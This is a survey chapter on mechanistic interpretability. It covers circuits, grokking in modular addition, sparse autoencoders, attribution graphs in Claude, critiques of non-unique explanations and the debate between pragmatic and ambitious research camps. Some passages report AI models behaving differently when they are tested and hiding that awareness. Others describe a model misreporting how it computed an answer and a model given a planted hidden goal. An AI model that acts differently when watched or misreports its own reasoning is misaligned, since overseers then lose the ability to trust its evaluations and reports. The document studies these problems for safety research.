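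## Reverse-engineering trained networks, from 2020

Even with a complete theory of training, researchers would have to look inside a particular network to find out how it works. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues began doing this with an image classifier called InceptionV1, in a series of articles called *Circuits*. Such work is now called mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports that Olah has compared it to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. A compiler turns readable code into machine instructions that are hard to read, but a patient engineer can work out from them what the program does. The comparison is imperfect because a network never had readable code to recover, so researchers have to assume that training produces something people can understand.

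### Features and circuits

They assume that a network encodes properties of its input as features, and that each feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activity. Suppose a layer has two units, with activities of 3 and 4. A feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) then has a strength of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, while one with the direction (0.8, −0.6) has a strength of 0. In the simplest case, the direction involves only one unit, as with the unit in NETtalk that responded only to vowels.

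Weights connect the features of one layer to those of the next. A circuit is a small group of connected features that does an identifiable job. In InceptionV1, for instance, some units respond to curves, and later units combine the curves into more complex shapes. Researchers hope that circuits carry out algorithms people can follow. They also hope that similar features and circuits appear in different networks, which Olah's school calls universality. If so, some of what they learn from small networks will apply to large ones.

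### Adding on a clock

The clearest success so far comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. They found that the network turns the numbers into angles and adds the angles.

We can follow the method on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 = 3. Each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Together they make 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is three o'clock. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it never has to subtract the full turn, because 450° and 90° have the same cosine and sine. For 7 these are −0.87 and −0.5, and for 8 they are −0.5 and −0.87. Two school formulas then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

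cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The network never converts this back into an angle. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer. On our clock, 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 both score 0.87, which is rather close. The solution is to add a second dial on which each hour is 150° instead of 30°, and to add up the scores:

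| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 30° dial | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Score on the 150° dial | 0.5 | −0.87 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The right answer gets the top score on every dial, but its neighbours' scores vary from dial to dial. This variation matters much more with 113 numbers, because on a dial that goes round once in 113 steps, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The trained network used five faster dials, which go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times in 113 steps. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours −1.97.

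Nanda and colleagues discovered this by recording how each part of the network responded to different inputs. The responses rose and fell in regular waves. The network's codes for the numbers used six of 56 possible frequencies, and its later steps made substantial use of only five. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency.

The waves could have been a by-product of some other method, so the researchers also altered the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Replacing the 433 units with their formulas didn't change the accuracy. The cosines and sines for the five frequencies take up ten directions in the hidden layer's activity. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by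 giving all 113 answers the same probability.

McCloskey complained in 1991 that the people who built a network could not say how it did its task. In this case they can describe the method in a few lines of trigonometry, although another network may learn the same task with a different algorithm.

### What happens during grokking

The same network shows grokking, the late jump from memorising to generalising. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

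Once the researchers knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them in earlier versions. They calculated two extra losses for each version. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, so it measures how well the clock method works by itself. Excluded loss removes those frequencies, so on the training pairs it measures how well the network could do by memorising.

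For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 the ordinary loss hardly changed on either set of pairs, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, because the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the clock. Performance on new pairs improved suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network got rid of the memorised answers that had been interfering with the clock.

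The cause seems to be weight decay, a part of the training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. This favours the clock, which needs smaller weights than memorising does. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without weight decay or some other regularisation, it never happened. With enough training data, the loss on both sets of pairs fell at the same time.

Engineers rarely encounter grokking, as Jeffares and van der Schaar pointed out, but the study by Nanda and colleagues is still useful because it shows that a sudden change in what a network can do may come from a gradual change inside it. Researchers can measure that gradual change if they know what to look for. However, Nanda and colleagues had to finish training to learn which frequencies to measure, and they could not predict when the sudden change would come.

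### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained to multiply modulo 113 does so by adding exponents on a clock, much as networks trained on addition add numbers. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of one suitable number, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. If we list the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies matter. Researchers who had looked for waves with the numbers listed by size found nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested a different and less readable algorithm.

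Mathematicians already knew the right terms for describing multiplication, but nobody knows in advance the right terms for describing a network that reads English. Describing it neuron by neuron (a neuron here is a hidden unit in a feed-forward layer) is difficult because many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. A famous one in an image classifier responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

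The leading explanation since 2022 has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes small models, built in that year, in which researchers could fully understand how this happens. Suppose three features share two neurons, with directions 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

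If only A is present, the activity is (1, 0). Measuring it along the three directions gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves just A. If A and B are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each measure 0.5 instead of 1. So the arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together, which is true of most things people write about. The first neuron would be confusing to look at alone because it responds to all three features.

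A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of many learned features, and its training reduces

(error in rebuilding the activity) + λ × (total strength of the features used)

where λ sets how strongly to penalise using features. The activity (1, 0) equals A, but it also equals 2A + B + C. The total strength is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the simpler description. In October 2023, Anthropic used this method to find a large number of interpretable features in a one-layer transformer, and in May 2024 it did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

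Researchers still have to choose how many features the autoencoder may learn. When they allow more, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers have no principled way to decide which set of features is right. The features can also change with the autoencoder's random starting weights.

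### Tracing one answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. To trace those steps, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced a transformer's feed-forward layers with a transcoder. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding the activity at one point. In this version, each feature can contribute to every later layer. The largest one built for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

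The imitation is imperfect. On a smaller test model, the version with the transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original only half the time, on prompts that the original got right without being very confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing part of each layer's output back in, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also fix where each position attends. The output then matches the original exactly, and the features affect one another in a simple way:

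contribution of feature s to feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a "say Austin" feature, while a "say a capital" feature has an activity of 1 and a weight of 0.8. Then "say Austin" receives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and 60% of that comes from "Texas". An attribution graph maps all these contributions. Removing the unimportant features cuts the number of features about tenfold and keeps about 80% of the behaviour the graph explains. That can still leave hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so people group related features by hand.

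The graph describes a modified copy of the model, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the original. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests for the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Claude, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features did not, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude gave words that weren't capitals. Swapping in California features, taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, changed the answer to Sacramento. These results are strong evidence that Claude uses the intermediate step, but not that it uses only that step.

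In the graph for 36 + 59, one path has features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. So Claude has memorised sums of single digits, as many people have, but not the sum of 36 and 59.

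The feature for adding 6 and 9 also appears in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the publication year, 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. This result is better evidence than the sum alone because it shows the same feature being used for addition in a very different text.

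Claude's explanation of this sum was that it had carried the 1. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features, which suggests that Claude hadn't used a different method there. The mismatch between its explanation and its computation doesn't show that Claude can never report on its own processing. Researchers have since tested that ability in other ways.

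Claude also seems to plan rhymes. In one couplet, the first line ends with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. A network trained to predict one token at a time can therefore prepare for a word several tokens ahead. But the researchers found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.

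Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. We therefore know that these mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how typical they are.

One gap in the graph is that it shows what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved, because the method fixes where each position attends. For example, when Claude gives the opposite of "small", an important step works by changing where the model attends, which the graph can't show. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later found a way to explain attention in terms of features and add it to the graphs.

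### Newer models and the return to neurons

Since Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024, researchers have extended circuit tracing to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a small Google model that takes images and text, though human experts worked out the final circuits. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators, with weaker results on one of the three models tested.

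Some striking results on newer language models come from methods that don't trace every step of the computation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words, and another copy to rebuild the pattern from the description. If the second copy rebuilds the pattern well, the description must contain much of the information in it. Anthropic used this method when checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. The training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods. The method also doesn't show how the model uses the information.

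Other researchers think the field gave up on neurons too early. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% are when the network has later architectural improvements and the same size and training data. Cammarata, who worked on the original *Circuits* articles and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the argument a working hypothesis.

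Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model with 35 billion weights. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Another model used these descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage.

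Both numbers are less impressive than they sound. The 2.9% higher loss is roughly what the scaling law measured by Kaplan and colleagues predicts for a model with 30% fewer weights. The 95% is for distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text, which is easy if the neuron responds to, say, mentions of Colorado. A harder test was to predict a neuron's activity token by token and replace the real activity with the predictions. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

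Part of the disagreement is about what makes a neuron polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that fires both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". When they looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

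However, readable neurons don't necessarily make a readable model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss within 2.9% of normal. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. The number matters more because it determines how many neurons someone has to deal with to explain an answer.

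Two leading groups have moved away from trying to understand whole networks. Nanda and the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work more directly useful for safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December. Developers now need to investigate real cases of misbehaviour. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading it. Neither team says a full account is impossible, but nobody has yet explained a current language model as completely as the network that adds modulo 113.

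### What kind of explanation this is

These explanations are all mechanistic, but they vary widely in scope. The clock explains how a network does all 12,769 of its sums, while an attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. In Marr's terms, the clock and the path from Dallas to Austin are both accounts at the level of representation and algorithm, but the path has large gaps where the error nodes are.

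Williams and colleagues think researchers should stop looking for a single correct way to divide up a network. A biologist can explain an animal by its organs or its cells, and neither account makes the other wrong. Similarly, a neuron, a feature and a group of features may all be useful parts, depending on whether someone wants to control a model or predict how it will generalise. This makes feature splitting less worrying, but some divisions are still better than others. For example, the ordinary frequencies were a poor choice for multiplication because they hid the algorithm.

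They also warn that "feature" can mean either a pattern inside the network or what that pattern represents. Researchers name a pattern "Texas" after reading the texts that activate it, and their experiments show that changing it changes the network's answer. They need a further argument to show that the pattern represents the state of Texas and not, for example, a set of words that often appear near Texan place names.

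Biderman and colleagues make a different complaint, that most studies of circuits describe a mechanism in one finished network without investigating why it developed. This can mislead people about what a part is for. Some image classifiers contain neurons that respond to only one class of image, and studying these neurons seemed a promising way to understand the classifiers. Later work showed that the neurons make the classifier worse and are left over from an early stage of training. Someone who examined only the finished network could easily think they were essential.

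The study of grokking is one exception to this complaint, and the best-known exception is the study of induction heads. A head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer. An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later contains "Mrs" again, the head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which adds to each position a record of the previous token, so the position of "Okafor" records that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", the induction head finds the position with that record and copies its token.

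In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training. At the same time, language models get much better at in-context learning, the use of earlier parts of a prompt to predict later ones without changing the model's weights. When the researchers altered the architecture in a way that changed when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted too. This is much stronger evidence that the heads contribute to in-context learning than finding them in a finished model, because it links their formation to the improvement.

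Later studies found that in-context learning can fade as training continues, and that models rely less on induction heads for tasks they have memorised in their weights. Induction heads may therefore be a better explanation of how in-context learning begins than of how a fully trained model does it.

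## Doubts about the mechanisms found, from 2023

Researchers usually accept a circuit if it reproduces the network's behavior and altering it changes the output as expected. Critics have found that very different explanations can pass the same tests, and that some methods find explanations even in networks that have learned nothing. Neuroscientists test their ideas about brains in similar ways, and in 2017 two researchers tried those methods on a machine that people already understood.

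### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Atari games console. Another group had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all of them. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a neuroscientist would treat a behaviour of an animal.

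Engineers know how this chip works at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording could therefore compare their results with the right answer, which nobody can do with a brain. The test conditions also favored their methods, because they could record everything without noise and disable any transistor.

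They first disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling 1,560 of them stopped all three games, and 1,565 made no difference. Another 186 stopped only one game. Each transistor does a small job, such as part of an addition, that isn't specific to any game, but a careless researcher might conclude from these results that some transistors are specialized for Donkey Kong.

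Other methods did little better. Some transistors switched on more often at certain levels of screen brightness, much as some neurons respond to light, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined did not directly control brightness. A method for detecting influence between regions correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. An analysis of all the transistors together picked out the chip's clock signal and the signal for reading or writing memory, both real parts of how it works. No method revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions.

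Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip isn't a brain or a neural network. They suggest that their results were so poor because they disabled transistors while the chip ran a whole game, rather than while it repeated one operation, and because they didn't know to search for adders. The network that adds modulo 113 was easier to study because it does only one thing and its researchers already knew the trigonometry it uses.

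### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether only one explanation passes the usual tests. They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check whether either "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true.

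The same activity can fit both. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, and the output is half of (unit 1 + unit 2 − 1):

| A | B | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If we count a unit as on when its activity is 1 or 2, unit 1 detects "A or B", unit 2 detects "not both", and the output is 1 when both units are on. If we count a unit as on only when its activity is 2, unit 1 detects "A but not B", unit 2 detects "B but not A", and the output is 1 when either unit is on. Both readings give the correct output for every input.

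An intervention can test the two readings. If we give the network two zeros but set unit 1 to 1, the value it has when only B is 1, the output should be 1 under the first reading and 0 under the second. The actual output is 0.5, so neither reading fully describes the network.

Méloux and colleagues therefore included interventions in their tests. Their XOR network had two hidden layers of three units, small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that could compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent readings in terms of logic gates, or 45,543 in total. They then did the reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for units that matched its steps when the researchers swapped activity between inputs. They tried only two of the 56 XOR formulas on their list. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching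 them to the units.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The second figure is an undercount because the search left out the larger circuits. No network had exactly one circuit with one reading.

These counts exaggerate the number of meaningfully different explanations, since a circuit with a harmless extra unit counts as a different circuit. But that doesn't explain how two different algorithms could both pass the intervention test. Larger models might be less ambiguous because they do many things at once. Networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several logical functions had fewer explanations than those trained on one, though the decline levelled off after four functions. However, when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

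Whether a network appears to implement an algorithm also depends on how complex a map researchers allow between the two. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They demonstrated this with language models that had random weights, using the task of completing sentences like "Ann and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to", where the answer is "Ann". The models couldn't do the task, but with a powerful enough map, the standard intervention test showed a 100% match with an algorithm that can.

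The map was calculating the answer itself. A random network usually keeps enough information to tell its inputs apart, and a complicated map can work out the answer from that information. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which assumes that the network encodes features as directions. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps could achieve a perfect match as training went on. How simple a map can be may therefore be better evidence of what a network has learned than whether any map exists.

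### Features that change with the random seed

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find the features a model really uses. If they do, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find mostly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets their starting weights.

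Paulo and Belrose matched the features of the two autoencoders one to one, choosing the pairs that were most alike overall. They measured likeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), for example, have a similarity of 0.8. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activity. Paulo and Belrose matched the features separately for each kind of direction, and called a feature shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

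Two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, each had about 32,000 features and shared 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The most similar feature in the other autoencoder, with a similarity of only about 0.1, responded to fragments of words. Someone who had trained only that second autoencoder might never have learned that the model's activity contains a pattern for those citations.

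The share also depends on the method. Autoencoders that penalise the total strength of their features agreed more than newer ones that keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders had found over 90% agreement. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a model's activity but not a complete list of what the model uses. In October 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reported that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible.

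### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had deliberately tested many spots without correcting for chance. If 1,000 spots each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will give one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights.

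Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They then trained autoencoders on the original and randomised models. A Llama model wrote a description of each sampled feature and used it to judge whether the marked words in a passage were the right ones.

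Descriptions of features from the random models often scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially for larger models. The test can still produce low scores. When Heap and colleagues also gave the trained model fresh random numbers for every word it read, the scores fell to nearly chance.

This is probably because a random network still responds consistently to each word. Its autoencoder can find a feature for "Colorado", for example, and the description "mentions of Colorado" will then score well. The trained models had more abstract features, particularly in later layers, whereas the random models' features mostly responded to one word or a few. The scores didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found something real in a trained model. The swaps of Texas for California in Claude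 are much stronger evidence, because they changed a capability that an untrained model doesn't have.

### Why finding circuits is hard

Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by always looking for the smallest circuit that performs the task. But Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that this and many related problems are intractable.

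A problem is tractable if some algorithm always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Adolfi and colleagues call a problem intractable if no such algorithm exists. For most of their problems, the finding of intractability depends on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

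One of their problems is called Bounded Local Sufficient Circuit:

- **Given:** a network M made of ordinary layers, one input x, and a whole number u no larger than the number of neurons in M.
- **Find:** a circuit C in M with at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), or report that there is none.

The task is to find u or fewer neurons that can give the network's answer to one input by themselves. Finding such a circuit is hard, although checking a proposed one is easy because we only have to run it once. A network with 100 neurons has about 5 × 10²⁰ sets of 20, and a computer that checked a billion sets per second would need about 17,000 years to check them all. A cleverer search may be much faster on many networks, but the proof rules out one that is fast on all of them.

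Finding a circuit that agrees with the network on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may be intractable. The difficulty remains for shallow networks, and for nearly minimal circuits under the kinds of approximation the researchers studied. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or one arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. Even counting the sufficient circuits is intractable, so nobody can expect to repeat the exhaustive search of the XOR network on a large model.

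Some weaker requests are tractable, such as finding a circuit that gives the right answer and contains at least one neuron whose removal changes it. We can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then putting the last one back. With 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 tests. The procedure guarantees only that one neuron is necessary, so the circuit may still contain many unnecessary ones. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method also removes parts one at a time, which may explain why the circuits it finds are interesting but neither minimal nor reliable on new inputs.

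These worst-case results show that no efficient method works for every network, but they don't show that trained networks are among the hard ones. Delivery companies, for example, plan good routes every day although finding the best route is intractable in general. Trained networks may have structure that makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far count against it. They also note that people can translate the problem stated above into a well-studied logic problem, for which existing software often works well.

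The proofs also concern the search for circuits, not human understanding. A researcher who guesses the right algorithm can skip much of the search and test the guess. So the results don't show that networks must remain opaque, though they make it unlikely that one automatic procedure will explain every network.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation only needs to help people predict and change what a network does. On this view, two explanations that do this equally well are equally good. Méloux and colleagues discuss an exchange of this kind from 2023 and 2024. Critics found that replacing part of a network's activity can switch on a normally dormant pathway, so an experiment may succeed for the wrong reason. The defenders answered that people could still use their explanation to predict and control the network's behaviour.

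This answer is good when someone uses the explanation only in situations like those where they tested it, but the differences can matter elsewhere. Our two readings of the XOR network gave the same predictions on every normal input, but opposite predictions when we changed one unit. Similarly, two explanations of why a model refuses harmful requests could match on all the test prompts but differ on an unusual one that nobody tried.

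Williams and colleagues also reply that several explanations can be true at different levels of detail, like those of an animal's organs and its cells. This removes some apparent conflicts, but Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations of the same behaviour at the same level, so their XOR algorithms do compete. They mention a better precedent from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Physicists can prove that these two agree, but nobody has a comparable proof for most pairs of circuits.

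A third reply is that the problem is real and calls for better tests. Jonas and Kording recommended trying new methods on systems with known answers, starting with the microprocessor. A random network is also a useful test, because a method shouldn't find learned computations there. Researchers can also plant something in a trained model. In one exercise, a team gave a language model a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. This tests a method on a realistic model, but a method that finds a planted goal may not find one that arose by itself.

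*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines parts of all three replies. It asks researchers to state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. They should then report how uncertain the explanation is and how many others fit equally well. Allowing fewer forms can help when too many explanations fit the same observations, but more varied interventions work better when a network has several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour.

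### The pragmatic and ambitious camps

By late 2025, researchers openly disagreed about whether to keep trying to understand whole networks. In a July interview with Rob Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described giving up hope of complete reverse-engineering. In December, Nanda (2025) explained the team's new policy in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Its members now choose a practical safety goal, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

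Their main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity that correlated with this awareness, and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised tests, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple method. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that it is hard to be sure the subtraction does nothing except remove the awareness.

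The team had also been disappointed by its own research. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by making them reconstruct network activity more accurately, but found it hard to tell how useful the improvements were. The researchers had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Another obstacle was self-repair. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the experiment doesn't reveal what the disabled part normally does.

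Leo Gao of OpenAI made the opposite case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Programmers can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but they find their wrong assumptions quickly with a debugger that shows the program's whole state. Gao expects full understanding to help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for instance when a model may be hiding its intentions. Gao also expects such understanding to be more likely to carry over to future systems. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

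Gao's evidence comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), for which Gao and colleagues trained a new kind of transformer with nearly all its weights set to zero, so each neuron has few connections. On simple tasks, these models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. A well-known circuit found in 2022 included over two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each. For behaviour of roughly similar complexity, the new circuits need about half a dozen channels and neurons.

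The comparison is a little unfair, as Gao says, because a model designed to be explained is easier to explain. Neurons outside the chosen circuits are also much harder to interpret, and the method can't produce models as capable as the leading ones. Gao first hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and expects to learn from it how to do the same for larger models. The exhaustive search for rival explanations would be worth repeating on a very small sparse network, since small circuits aren't necessarily unique.

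The camps also disagree about how to measure progress. Gao wants to test explanations by replacing a feature's activity with what its description predicts, or removing everything outside a circuit, and seeing whether the model still works. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which Gao takes as a sign that there is plenty of progress left to measure. Nanda's team would judge ambitious work by whether it helps with practical tasks.

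One reader replied to Gao that nobody can know a large model completely, because it contains too much detail, and that even one reliable answer requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The reader saw little difference between the pragmatic approach and one that aims only for more reliable answers. A reader of Nanda's announcement thought Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and worried that demanding results within ten years would discourage such discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

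Nanda's team considers ambitious work one bet among several and doesn't call for it to stop, but argues that an additional researcher will probably achieve more with practical problems. The evidence about rival explanations can't settle that claim, because it is about how to divide people's time. Rival explanations do make Gao's goal harder to reach, since predicting how a model will behave in a new situation requires ruling out explanations that a practical project can ignore.

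In 2026 both the ambitious and the pragmatic sides found support. The essay *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argued that judging research by practical results rewards whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Its example was natural language autoencoders, whose verbal descriptions of a model's activity may be false and don't show which part of the activity they came from. The work on readable neurons that autumn gave ambitious researchers a possible alternative to autoencoders, with units that don't depend on a random seed. But in December the Anthropic team whose circuit tracing Gao had listed among the ambitious approaches moved toward the pragmatic approach.

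## Whether architecture explains cognition, from 2023

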